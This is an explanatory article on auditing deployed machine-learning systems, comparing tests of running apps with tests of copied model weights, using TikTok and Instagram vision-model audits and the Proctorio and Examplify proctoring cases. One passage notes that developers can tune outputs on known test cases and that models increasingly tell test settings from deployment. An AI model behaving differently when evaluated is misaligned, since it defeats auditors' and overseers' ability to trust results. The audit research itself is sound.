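# Ecological validity and access to model weights in audits of deployed machine-learning systems

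## What do ecological validity and access to weights mean in an audit?

Researchers outside a company can audit one of its machine-learning systems by testing the product that people use, or by getting the model inside the product and testing it on its own. Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app, which estimates the age of the person in front of the camera, mistakes many ten-year-olds for teenagers. The auditor can install the app on a phone, show it photographs of children whose ages are known and record the estimates. Or the auditor can copy the model file out of the app, load it on a laptop and run the same photographs through it. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) found a model of this sort in TikTok's camera and tested it inside the running app.

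The laptop test is quicker to repeat, and it lets the auditor look inside the model for whatever pushes the estimate up. But children use the model through the phone app, which may crop the camera image before the model gets it and apply an age limit afterwards, so an error that appears in one test may not appear in the other. The phone test therefore has greater ecological validity, the degree to which a result obtained under test conditions holds for the system as people use it. However, the auditor learns little from it about where the error comes from.

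### The model and the system around it

An audit is a structured test of a system to answer a stated question, such as whether its errors differ between groups of people. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation. Internal auditors belong to the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, do neither. A university researcher who tests an app on their own initiative is also a third party, and the vendor has usually signed no agreement to give them access.

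The age-estimating model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections, and "weight" is the usual name for the strength of one connection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains. Weights are just numbers, in large models billions of them. Together with the architecture, the plan of layers and connections, they determine what the model puts out for a given input. (Chatbots add some randomness when they pick words.)

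Everything that handles data around the model is the pipeline. If $f_w$ stands for the model with weights $w$, and $x$ for what the camera records, then the product computes something like

$$y = h(f_w(g(x)))$$

where $g$ is the preparation of the input and $h$ is whatever happens to the model's output before it has any effect. An auditor who copies the weights and the architecture has $f_w$. The auditor does not thereby have $g$ or $h$.

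In the age example, $g$ would include a step that finds the face and crops the image to it. If the app crops tightly and the auditor's script leaves in hair and background, the same weights receive different pictures and can return different ages. If the face-finding step misses some children's faces, those children never reach the age model, so testing that model alone will not reveal the failure.

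A threshold in $h$ can matter just as much. Suppose a model overestimates the age of every twelve-year-old, by one year in one group of children and by three years in another. One app rejects anyone the model estimates to be under 16, so it rejects both groups, and an audit of who gets in finds no difference between them. Another app uses the same weights with a limit of 14, so it rejects the first group, estimated at 13, and admits the second, estimated at 15. An auditor with only the weights would find the same two-year gap for both apps and could not tell from it whether either app treats the groups differently.

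Chatbots have even more layers. A developer can put standing text, called system instructions, before the user's input, and can run filters that stop some requests from reaching the model or withhold some of its answers. Two chatbots with identical weights can therefore differ in tone, in what they refuse and in what they get wrong. An auditor has to measure how much they differ in practice.

The EU AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes models as essential components of AI systems but notes that they "do not constitute AI systems on their own". To become systems, they need further components, such as a user interface.

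Black-box access lets an auditor give a system inputs and observe its outputs, and nothing more. An auditor testing a product this way cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. If the phone app gives a good estimate, its model may be good, or the model may be poor and another part of the app may be correcting its output.

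In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, Cen and Alur made a much stronger claim for black-box results, that they "are guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice". They define black-box access as querying a function $f$ on inputs of the auditor's choice and observing $f(x)$. The guarantee is reasonable for the function the auditor queries, but it covers no other. An auditor who queries the bare model learns about $f_w$, while users interact with the deployed system, $h(f_w(g(x)))$.

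Part of their case was a contrast with people, who can behave differently when they know they are being audited. That contrast has weakened, because Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can adjust the outputs on exactly those cases, and models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2024 version of Cen and Alur's paper claims more narrowly that evidence from black-box access can be definitively attributed to the AI system, but this doesn't establish which system the auditor was querying.

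### Where "ecological validity" comes from

The term "ecological validity" comes from psychology. Egon Brunswik, who introduced it, studied how an organism uses cues it can sense directly to infer things it cannot. He used the term for the correlation coefficient between a cue and the thing it indicates, which had nothing to do with how lifelike a study is.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, explain ecological validity with the example of a person who guesses a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. The ecological validity of hair colour as a cue is its correlation with true age. Brunswik called the correlation between hair colour and the guesses cue utilisation, and he called the match between guesses and true ages achievement. People may rely on a cue that is only weakly related to age. An age-estimating model could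 fail in the same way if glasses were correlated with age in its training photographs but not among its users.

Brunswik objected that laboratory experiments distorted these correlations. In the rat experiments of his day, food might always lie behind the black door and never behind the white one, so door colour predicted food perfectly. Cues are rarely that reliable outside the laboratory. He proposed representative design, in which researchers define the population of situations they want to draw conclusions about and then sample situations from it, as they sample people.

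Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, summarises this as a rule that one may generalise only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, accuses psychologists of a double standard. They would recruit fifty to several hundred people, have them all judge the same person's character, and then report how well people judge others in general. An auditor can make the same mistake by running ten thousand photographs through one phone, in good light, on one version of the app. The auditor has then sampled many faces but only one phone, one lighting condition and one version.

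The term later came to mean what Brunswik had called representative design, or something vaguer. Hammond dates the change to the early 1970s and attributes it to careless usage by someone he could not identify. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term to mean generalisation beyond the laboratory. He defends both senses, arguing that the ecological validity of an experiment's cues determines that of the experiment. The newer sense now prevails. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines ecological validity as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or can generalise to, real-world environments. Its entry also criticises researchers for using the term as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's.

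Holleman and colleagues would rather drop this usage. In a longer article, *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020), they argue that the popular concept is ill-formed and too unspecific to solve the problem of generalisation. There is no agreed definition or way to score a study, so researchers can call the same experiment ecologically valid or invalid without giving a reason. They trace the same dispute to the end of the nineteenth century, when Wesley Mills objected that the cats in Edward Thorndike's puzzle boxes could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them. In their view, later attempts to rate studies on scales from artificial to natural, or from simple to complex, do not help much because nobody has said how to measure either. They advise researchers to name the context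 they are studying, such as attention while baking a cake with someone or sitting in a waiting room, instead of referring to "real-world social attention".

For audits, the practical demand is what matters. The Encyclopedia's entry roughly holds that words can change their meaning without harm, which seems right about the word but doesn't address that demand. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, whom Holleman and colleagues also discuss, had a definition that fits audits rather well: a study is ecologically valid to the extent that the environment its subjects experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. By that standard, testing a copied model on a laptop is fine if the auditor's question is about the model, but it becomes a problem when the auditor draws a conclusion about the app.

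A claim that an audit has high ecological validity needs to specify the users, system version and use for which the audit is valid.

- *Users.* A test on adults' faces says little about toddlers, and a test on new phones may say little about people with old ones.
- *Version.* Vendors replace models without telling anyone. When the team that had audited Instagram looked again after publication, it found a new model with more than 1,500 visual concepts, where the old one had somewhat over 500, according to *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box* in Communications of the ACM.
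- *Use.* An age estimate that picks a cartoon filter and one that decides who may open an account can come from the same weights, and the same error matters far more in the second case. West and colleagues did not find out what either app did with the values its models computed, so their results hold for the estimates and not for any decision that might follow.

These questions also apply to the companies' own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it turns out to be.

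### Six routes to a deployed model

An auditor's options depend partly on where the model runs. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, so an auditor who owns the device has the model's files, though often in encrypted or obscure form. An auditor can reach a model on the vendor's servers only through the product or through an API, an interface that lets software query the model directly.

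| Route | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The product as used | What users get | Which component produced it, and any value that the app never displays |
| The instrumented product | The model's inputs and outputs while the app runs | The computation inside the model, and often what the outputs are for |
| The vendor's API | Answers to as many chosen queries as the budget allows | Whether the product uses the same version, settings and filters |
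| A copied model file | Weights and architecture, open to any analysis | The pipeline, and whether the app still uses this file |
| A reconstruction from outputs | An approximate copy, open to any analysis | The original weights, and the inputs on which the copy goes wrong |
| Weights handed over by the owner | The weights, with whatever documents come along | Anything that the owner leaves out, which may include the pipeline |

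The top row is the only one in which the auditor observes pure default behaviour, which is what an application does with its model in ordinary use when the auditor has changed nothing. Instrumentation adds monitoring to the running program to record its internal inputs and outputs. The model still runs inside the app, but the app may behave slightly differently. For example, TikTok and Instagram both seemed to run fewer functions when West and colleagues attached their monitoring tool.

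Extraction is copying the weights out of the product that contains them. Extraction and instrumentation both generally require some reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. If the vendor has locked the weights file, extraction may also involve circumvention, which in copyright law means bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a protected work. Some researchers can rely on a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects good-faith research from legal action or the loss of an account.

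In reconstruction, the auditor builds an approximate copy of the model from its outputs, without using the weights file. The copy may agree with the original on nearly every input the auditor tried and still differ on others. Even if the outputs match, the internals may not, since networks with quite different weights can compute the same function. Findings from the copy's weights are therefore at best hypotheses about the original.

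### Closeness to use and depth of access

Closeness to use and depth of access are separate dimensions, so the routes can't be ranked on a single scale from realism to insight. The two correlate mostly because of what vendors allow. An API can be further from real use than the running app and give no deeper access. A reconstruction gives the auditor every internal value of a model that no user has ever interacted with.

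Casper and colleagues describe several levels of access. Grey-box access goes beyond black-box access by giving the auditor limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run computations on a model's weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, from which an auditor could learn which version shipped and with what filters. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters, so the developer can allow a deep audit without releasing the weights.

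Auditors can analyze a model's weights without taking the model out of its pipeline. A vendor could let them run these analyses on the version serving users, with its usual input preparation and filters in place, which would give the audit both closeness to deployment and depth of access. The obstacles are mostly practical. Cen and Alur name the protection of trade secrets, security and privacy, and auditors' limited budgets and expertise. They conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access, and more when the question requires it, while Casper and colleagues hold that rigorous audits need more from the start. This disagreement is about depth, and even an auditor with full access to a model file still has to check whether the app runs that file.

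## How were the vision models in TikTok and Instagram audited without taking their weights?

West and colleagues found vision models inside TikTok and Instagram on Android phones and recorded what each model received and returned while the app was running. Because they never took the models out of the apps, they did not have to check whether a copied file matched the shipped product. They wanted to know what the models infer about people from their images, and whether the inferences are worse for some groups than for others.

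The project began in September 2022. Companies were moving image analysis from their servers onto users' phones, so they could keep a promise that photos stay on the device and still analyse them. Members of the group had also found that the videoconferencing program Webex measured a user's audio while the microphone was muted. They suspected that apps might do something similar with the camera.

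### Finding the model and tracing its inputs and outputs

The first stage was to find out when a model runs. A large app makes tens of thousands of function calls a second, and logging them all would overwhelm the phone. Vendors also scramble function names, so an auditor can't search for one called "estimate age", but the data often stays readable. West and colleagues changed the phone's operating system to log calls at a few strategic points, along with their inputs and outputs. They then used the app and searched the log for words typical of machine-learning code and for numbers between 0 and 1, which might be probabilities. In TikTok, they found messages with a face count, an age and a value labelled "boy_prob".

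Earlier researchers mostly looked for models by reading an app's code. That can turn up code that the app never runs, and it missed TikTok's vision model, which runs entirely in a low-level part of the app that those methods did not trace.

In the second stage, the researchers started from what they had found and traced the data back to the model's input and forward to where the app saves or deletes the output. They did this by reading the app's code and watching it run. This step is necessary because an app might estimate age from a user's behaviour as well as their face, and a test that varied only the photograph would then miss part of the input. In the notation of the previous section, the second stage recovers $g$ and as much of $h$ as the auditors can follow.

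TikTok's software took frames straight from the camera, prepared them, ran the model on them and wrote the results to an encrypted file on the phone. It did this whenever the camera was open, even if the user had not chosen a filter. Instagram ran its model when a user selected a photo for a Reel (a short video), before the user posted anything. The app shrank the photo to 224 by 224 pixels, and the model returned 512 scores between 0 and 1, each for a "concept" such as beard, pizza or Eiffel Tower. The app then selected the ten highest scores for further processing.

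The third stage was to give the models test images, and the two apps called for different methods.

### TikTok: photographs on a screen

TikTok's model was already analysing whatever the camera captured, so the researchers only had to show the camera faces. In a dark, isolated room, they pointed a phone at a screen that displayed photographs for two weeks, while a program recorded TikTok's estimates for each one. The photographs came from FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 face images labelled by sex, seven ethnic groups and nine age ranges.

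The analysis covers only the 44,903 photographs in which TikTok detected exactly one face. Because the researchers discarded images in which it found none, their comparisons leave out any disparity between groups in how often the app fails to detect a face.

To compare groups they used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which sorts all the scores from lowest to highest, replaces each score with its rank and checks whether some groups have higher ranks than others. For $N$ scores in $k$ groups, where group $i$ has $n_i$ scores and a mean rank of $\bar{R}_i$, the test statistic (ignoring ties) is

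$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \left(\bar{R}_i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the groups do not differ, every mean rank should be close to the overall mean, $(N+1)/2$, and $H$ should be small. The p-value is the probability of getting an $H$ at least as large as the one observed if the groups do not differ. Because the test uses ranks, it works for scores that do not follow a bell curve, such as TikTok's.

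Running many tests can produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With nine age ranges, for instance, the threshold would fall to about 0.0056.

In a sample of more than 40,000 images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The researchers ran simulations to estimate power, the probability that a test detects a difference, and looked for values above 0.8. They call the settings of 100, 500 and 1,000 per group effect sizes, but these look more like sample sizes. Either way, high power shows that a difference is easy to detect but is a poor measure of its size. The medians and the spread of the scores are more informative here than the p-values.

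The clearest result is that the model overestimated the ages of young children. For those aged 0 to 2, the median predicted age was 13, TikTok's minimum age for an account, so the model put at least half of them at 13 or older. The medians for the other young age ranges were also too high. This finding hardly depends on the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups with one another rather than with their true ages.

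Within most age ranges, the predicted ages also differed between ethnic groups, and the model did best on young people from the Asian groups. The differences mostly faded among older people. For those aged 70 and over, the p-value was 0.038, which is below the usual significance threshold but above the corrected one.

TikTok's chief executive had told Congress that the company compares the age a user gives with the videos the user posts. West and colleagues conclude that if TikTok relied on this model to verify ages, it would fail to classify children properly. Toddlers are not the children most likely to open an account, so the important mistake for age verification is taking a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old. FairFace can't measure that mistake because one of its age ranges runs from 10 to 19.

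The value labelled "boy_prob" seemed to be the probability that a face is male. The scores were most spread out for Black people of both sexes, and the model's confidence was highest for East and Southeast Asian faces. Confidence was also low for young children, whose sex is hard to tell from a face, and for the oldest people.

In a 2025 account of the project, members of the team wrote that the model was "highly inaccurate" at identifying the gender of Black people. The original study's results are weaker than this claim. With a cut-off of 0.5, a man who scores 0.6 would be classified correctly, as would one who scores 0.95. How many people the app would misclassify depends on its cut-off, if it has one, and the researchers didn't know it.

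### Instagram: images inserted inside the app

Instagram's model starts only when a user selects a photo, which makes testing tens of thousands of images by hand impractical. The researchers stored the test images on the phone and replaced the step in which the app starts its model. The replacement code converted each stored image to the model's input format, ran the app's own model on it and recorded the 512 scores. The app then resumed its original task.

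This method removes the camera and the lighting, so the model gets a clean copy of every image. But the auditors have to start the model and convert the images themselves, based on their reconstruction of the app, whereas on TikTok the app did both. If they got a step wrong, the scores would be wrong.

A label such as "bagel" might not mean what it seems to mean, so the researchers first checked 87 of the concepts against ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Scores were higher when the object was in the picture. They then ran 42,130 FairFace photographs through the model to study two age-related concepts. The "child" scores were correctly higher for people under 20, but the "baby" scores varied a lot for the very youngest. The "child" scores differed between ethnic groups in every age range except 70 and over. (The paper's next sentence has it the other way round for younger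 people, which is probably a slip.)

FairFace has no labels for glasses or beards, so the researchers tested facial features on faces they generated with a text-to-image model. The set covered Asian, Black, Indian and White men and women. It had 28,919 image-concept pairs, each made up of one face and one feature to look for, and people checked about 89% of them. The main accuracy results use only the checked images.

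West and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If $s^{+}$ is the model's score for a random image that has the feature and $s^{-}$ its score for a random image that lacks it, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = 100 \times P(s^{+} > s^{-})$$

For each concept, the table lists the groups with the lowest and highest AUC. AUC is 100 for a perfect model and 50 for random guessing.

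| Concept | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Asian women, 78.0 | White men, 94.2 |
| Sunglass | Indian women, 81.9 | White men, 96.4 |
| Eyewear | Asian women, 64.7 | Black women, 77.5 |
| Beard | Asian men, 67.6 | Asian women, 83.0 |
| Blond | White men, 72.5 | Black women, 98.3 |
| Long hair | White women, 64.9 | Black women, 83.0 |
| Jewelry | White women, 55.6 | White men, 70.5 |
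| Braiding | Indian women, 15.2 | White men, 84.3 |
| Hair | Indian women, 34.6 | Black men, 57.2 |

The model ranks a White man with glasses above one without them 94% of the time, but does the same for Asian women only 78% of the time. No group comes last on every concept in the table. Indian women come last on three, White women on two, and White men on blond hair. In an article by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, however, one of the researchers said the model "seemed biased against one group", without naming it.

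Some of these numbers may be unreliable. An AUC of 15 for braids on Indian women means the model usually gave higher scores to faces without braids. The model may really do that, or very few of the 291 images may have shown braids. The researchers do not report how many did. The set also had no blond Asian women and no blond Indian people of either sex.

That gap also affects the significance tests. The researchers tested whether the scores for ten facial concepts (the nine in the table, plus "blonde" as a separate label) differed by sex, by ethnicity and across all eight groups. Of the 30 tests, all except the one for sunglasses by sex were significant. But these tests compare scores, which should differ if one group has more of the feature. A perfect beard detector would give men higher beard scores than women in any set where more of the men had beards. So most of the 29 significant results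 are not evidence of unequal accuracy, although the AUC figures are.

The researchers also looked for spurious associations, which link a group to a concept unrelated to faces. They replaced the background of each generated face with plain grey, so that scenery could not explain the scores, and ran the images again. They kept the concepts whose scores averaged above 0.15 in at least one group and tested whether the highest-scoring group differed from the others. "Great wall of china" was associated with Asian women, "nudity" with White men, "video game" with Black women, "rabbit" with Black men and "skydiving" with Indian men.

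Those pictures had a plain grey background with no wall, so the vision model must have been responding to the people or to their clothing, pose and lighting, which the text-to-image model determined. The researchers cite evidence that such generators reproduce the biases of ordinary photographs, so some of the associations may come from how the generator draws each group. Others on the list, such as "blonde" for White women and "beard" for Indian men, may not be spurious. Real photographs matched for dress and lighting would help to show whether the vision model was responding to the people themselves or to how the generator drew them.

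### Why the researchers did not take the weights

West and colleagues tested the models through the apps' default behaviour. They argue that this ensures ecological validity and avoids accessing or reconstructing the weights, "which has ethical and legal implications". They also write that stealing the model or reconstructing its weights infringes the vendor's intellectual property. They consulted their university's lawyers, opened new accounts, did not interact with other users and used no personal images.

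Their 2025 account adds a more practical reason. Before they developed their own method, they looked for calls to popular machine-learning libraries and tried published techniques for extracting models from phones. Neither approach worked, because the apps scrambled their code and ran the models at a low level. So they were partly forced to work without the weights, at least for TikTok. The technical reasons in the original paper, such as a closed model format, all concern TikTok, while Instagram ran its model through PyTorch, a common open-source library.

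This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 University of Wisconsin-Madison article, which said the team did not try to extract or reverse-engineer the vision model itself because that would violate the apps' terms of service. Both accounts can be true if the researchers used the extraction techniques only to look for models and never to copy one, and the 2025 account does mention the techniques as part of the search. The 2024 paper adds to the confusion by saying that it shows how the researchers "extract" TikTok's model, although the method it describes copies no weights.

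The word "itself" matters in the university's sentence. The researchers left the model's weights alone, but to trace its inputs and outputs they had to decompile both apps, or turn the shipped programs back into readable code. Their method therefore avoids the legal risk of copying a model but not that of decompiling an app. Whether the law allows decompiling is a separate question, so instrumentation may not be a lawful alternative to extraction.

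### How close were the tests to ordinary use?

The claim to ecological validity is strongest for the model and the software around it. TikTok's own code took the frames from the camera, prepared them and ran the model, on a phone with the manufacturer's version of Android and a copy of the app from Google's store. The claim is weaker for Instagram. The researchers describe both methods as using the app's default behaviour, but they replaced part of the Instagram app and fed it thousands of images in a row, which no user does.

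The images are a bigger problem. TikTok's users film live, moving faces in daylight or lamplight, whereas the test phone was pointed at still photographs on a screen in a dark room. This could affect the age estimates in particular. A model given poor images may guess closer to typical ages, which would raise its estimates for toddlers, so some of the gap between 2 and 13 could come from the screen. It is unlikely that all of it does, since the same set-up was used for every age group, but the study has no comparison with live faces to confirm this.

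Monitoring an app in this way requires a phone whose owner has unlocked full control over the operating system. Apps can detect this modification, as West (2025) says in *AI Models On Mobile Phones*, a lecture on the project. Such checks are common. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) studied 6,281 Android apps that call Play Integrity, Google's service for checking that a device is genuine. Most of the checks came from third-party packages inside the apps, and most of the apps combined the service with other defences.

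The scores that the researchers recorded came from the apps' models, and nothing suggests that either app altered them. But both apps seemed to run fewer functions while being monitored, so the researchers may have missed some. TikTok contained code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, which never ran during the study. The app could also load other models in place of the one they tested, but those were not on the phone. Instagram had a database with columns for scores such as "smiling" and "food", but the stored values were always zero. These features could be abandoned, meant for other users, or switched off when the app detects a modified phone. The researchers could not determine which, so although the study is good evidence that the apps ran the models it describes, they may also have run others.

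Finally, nobody outside the companies knows what the scores were for. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised this in a note published with it. They found it unclear whether the apps used the models and whether the apps had "behaved faithfully in the test setting", and they doubted the relevance of the results without that information.

The doubt is fair. Instagram, for example, passed on only the ten highest of the 512 scores. If "jewelry" is not in the top ten for a photo, an error in its score affects later steps only by leaving a place for another concept. The researchers measured accuracy on the full list. An audit closer to the product would measure how often a wrong concept reaches the top ten, and whether that happens more in some groups. The researchers had the scores they needed to do this.

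### When the models run, and what users thought of it

Auditing the running apps revealed when they used their models, which cannot be learned from the weights alone. TikTok analysed faces whenever the camera was open, and Instagram analysed photos that the user might never post.

For *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 adults in the summer of 2024 and let them try the TikTok and Instagram vision models on their own faces and photos. Earlier studies of how people feel about social media algorithms had often relied on patents or simulations, but these participants could watch a real model estimate their age.

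Before the demonstration, the researchers asked the 21 participants whether Instagram might apply machine learning to an image when they opened it, edited it, used face filters or posted it. Ten chose all four, and only one of the other eleven chose opening a photo, which is about when the model ran. Participants disliked that TikTok's model ran without any sign that it was on, and one recalled using the phone in the shower. They found Instagram's model more consensual because they had to pick a photo first, but 19 thought its long list of concepts looked random. When asked to choose, ten preferred TikTok's model and seven preferred Instagram's.

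Two weeks after the last interview, the researchers sent all participants a survey. Eight of the 17 who replied said they had changed their behaviour, for example by using Instagram less or denying TikTok access to the camera. Four of the eight had said in the interview that they would not change anything. These are self-reports from a small, highly educated group recruited through a university mailing list, with no comparison group, so the figure of eight is weak evidence. The reactions to the timing are more useful because they suggest that auditing only accuracy would have missed what bothered people most about TikTok.

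The interviews could also have tested the screen method, since they put 21 live faces of known age range in front of the same kind of model. But the study was about reactions, and the researchers did not report how far off the estimates were. All the participants were adults, so the results would not have settled the question about toddlers.

### Repeating the audit

The Instagram results come from version 309 of the app. The researchers later found a larger model but published no accuracy figures for it, so we don't know whether the gap for eyeglasses remains.

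Repeating the tests would take considerable work because the scrambled names can change with the device and the version of the app. The researchers had to adapt their tools for each copy. The conference's reviewers called the approach more of a guide to reverse engineering than a recipe for automated testing at scale. Two members of the team have since studied audio in *Analysis of Always-Listening Services on Android* (Cao, West and Fawaz, 2026).

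The audit also depended on both apps leaving the functions that ran these two models open to monitoring. West and colleagues explain in the interview study that the apps check for modified phones at sign-in and protect some of their functions against monitoring. The protected functions included the ones that downloaded the models, which limited what the researchers could learn. In the lecture, West lists new defences for on-device models as future work, because attackers can easily attach to the code that runs the models. A vendor that adopts such defences will also lock out auditors, who attach to the same code.

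## What do audits of copied model files show about the product?

A test of a copied model file supports a conclusion about the product only if the product runs that model on similar inputs and acts on the output in a known way. Evidence of this was hard to get in three cases from 2021 and 2022, involving the exam-monitoring programs Proctorio and Examplify and an image-matching model in Apple's iPhone software.

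### How often researchers could reach the files

Model files in apps used to be easy to get. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models. The researchers also report extracting models from 66% of the apps that used encryption. That figure probably covers only the apps they tried, because the 18 distinct models they recovered served 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models.

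If dozens of apps license the same face-recognition model, auditors can learn something about all of them by testing one file, though each app may prepare its images differently and set its own limits.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 iPhone apps. They picked some of the apps because they expected to find models in them, so that proportion is not a fair estimate of how common such models are. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps, which they included whether or not they expected to find a model, 190 (about 8%) had models.

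In the latest count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 of Apple's own model files from its operating systems and found readable parameters in 368. Their check was lenient, and they acknowledge that a stricter one would exclude 43 of the 281 weight files they counted as readable.

Researchers cannot always run the model files they copy. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study, *DeMistify*, whose tool ran 82.73% of the models. *DeMistify* also reused the apps' own services around the models, which helps. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that in a small pilot with encrypted models, an existing method failed on nearly half of them, partly because the recovered files often lacked a description of their inputs and outputs or of the processing before and after the model.

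An auditor can run a model incorrectly without noticing. If a network is designed for brightness values between 0 and 1 and the auditor supplies values between 0 and 255, it will usually still return an answer, and the answer may show no sign of the mistake.

### Proctorio and the public face detector

Proctorio watches students through their webcams during exams and flags them to the instructor if it can't detect a face. In 2021 Lucy Satheesan, a student at a college that used the software, examined the code of its Chrome extension. She found that the face-detection files had the same names as those of OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, according to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. She also showed Motherboard that the extension's detector and OpenCV's performed identically on the same set of faces, and a security researcher reproduced her analysis.

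Satheesan then ran the OpenCV models on images containing nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, the collection that West and colleagues used on TikTok and Instagram. The models found no face in 57% of the images labelled as including Black faces. The failure rate was 41% for Middle Eastern faces, 40% for White, 37% for East Asian, 35% for Southeast Asian or Indian and 33% for Latinx faces. The detector did much worse on Black faces than on any other group, but it did badly on every group, as The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers because testing software* (2021) also pointed out.

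Proctorio disputed both the model and the images. In 2021 the company would not tell Motherboard whether it had fine-tuned OpenCV's models (trained them further for its own purpose). According to *Setting the Record Straight*, a Proctorio blog post on OpenCV revised in October 2023, the software includes OpenCV's default models alongside Proctorio's own, which were trained on webcam images with equal groups by perceived gender, skin tone and age. The company acknowledges that the default models might be biased, but says outside testers had used outdated files or decoys.

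If a product ships with two models, finding one of them in the package does not show that the product uses it. Satheesan's comparison on the same faces is stronger evidence if it tested the working extension and not just the files inside it, but Motherboard's description is unclear on this point. Watching which file the extension loads during an exam would have shown which model it uses, and West and colleagues did something similar for TikTok.

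However, Proctorio's account is no easier to check. The company shows its external audit reports to current and prospective customers but refused to give one to the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). RTL Nieuws then ran its own test and also found that the software detected Black faces worst.

In a companion post, also called *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio objects to the FairFace images. They include children, cartoons, photos of photos, replaced backgrounds and people hiding their faces, and none came from a webcam. The company concludes that the collection can't test a product meant for people sitting at a computer.

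This is a good objection to the failure rates themselves, since software that missed 40% of White faces in ordinary use would be close to useless. Either FairFace is harder than a webcam feed or Proctorio was running something better than OpenCV's defaults. The objection is weaker against the gap between groups, because odd pictures would produce a gap only if they were more common among the Black faces or if the detector failed on them more often when the skin was dark. The latter would be the kind of bias students had complained about, since many of them sit exams in poor light. Anyone with the models could also use FairFace's age labels to rerun the test without the children.

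Records of real exams avoid the problem with the images. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* cites those of Robin Pocornie, a student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who said the software did not recognise her because of her skin colour. She got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay that the company attributes to her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that a Dutch human rights body ruled in October 2023 that the university had not discriminated against her. Because the exam records cover only one student, they can't reveal a difference between groups.

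Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) studied another product, Respondus Monitor, at the University of Louisville, and had records from enough students to look for disparities by skin tone. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, they analysed the reports that the software had sent to instructors after exams in four science courses in autumn 2020. They sorted the 357 students by skin tone from photographs. On average, the software detected students' faces for 78% of the exam for the 41 with darker skin, 87% for the 187 with medium skin and 92% for the 129 with lighter skin. It flagged students with darker skin as missing from the frame 4.79 times per exam, compared with 0.83 times for those with lighter skin.

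To check whether the students had behaved differently, the researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available. They found no significant differences between groups in signs of cheating or in how often students left the frame. They did find a small difference in lighting, with darker- and medium-skinned students more often lit from behind or from the side. They doubt that this explains gaps this large, but the effect of the lighting can't be separated from that of the model using exam records. The skin-tone groups are also rough. When two raters classified 40 of the photographs on a six-point scale, they agreed only 47% of the time, so the researchers merged the categories into three.

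The Louisville results make it more plausible that exam software in real use has trouble with darker skin. They do not confirm Satheesan's figures. Those came from different models and counted failures per image, whereas the Louisville figures are shares of exam time. It is still unknown whether the version of Proctorio that students used in 2021 had a gap of 17 percentage points between Black and White faces, or any gap.

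### Examplify and the choice of test images

The match between model and product was more certain for Examplify, which 99 of the top 180 American law schools used. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse engineered the program and found that it verified students' identity with face-api.js, a public face-recognition library, and publicly available pretrained models. They could therefore test the public models without extracting anything from the program.

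Examplify compares the student's face with an existing photograph before the exam starts. It can repeat the check during the exam if the institution wants it to. For two pictures $a$ and $b$, the model computes a distance $d(a,b)$, and the software accepts them as the same person if the distance is no greater than a threshold $\tau$. That allows two kinds of error:

$$\text{FNMR} = P(d > \tau \mid \text{same person}), \qquad \text{FMR} = P(d \le \tau \mid \text{different people})$$

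The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of honest students the check would reject. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostors it would accept. A higher threshold lowers the FNMR and raises the FMR.

Burgess and colleagues ran face-api.js and four other models on four public collections of face images. Three of the collections had enough people of different races for a comparison. The table gives the results for face-api.js.

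| Image set | FMR | FNMR, all | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
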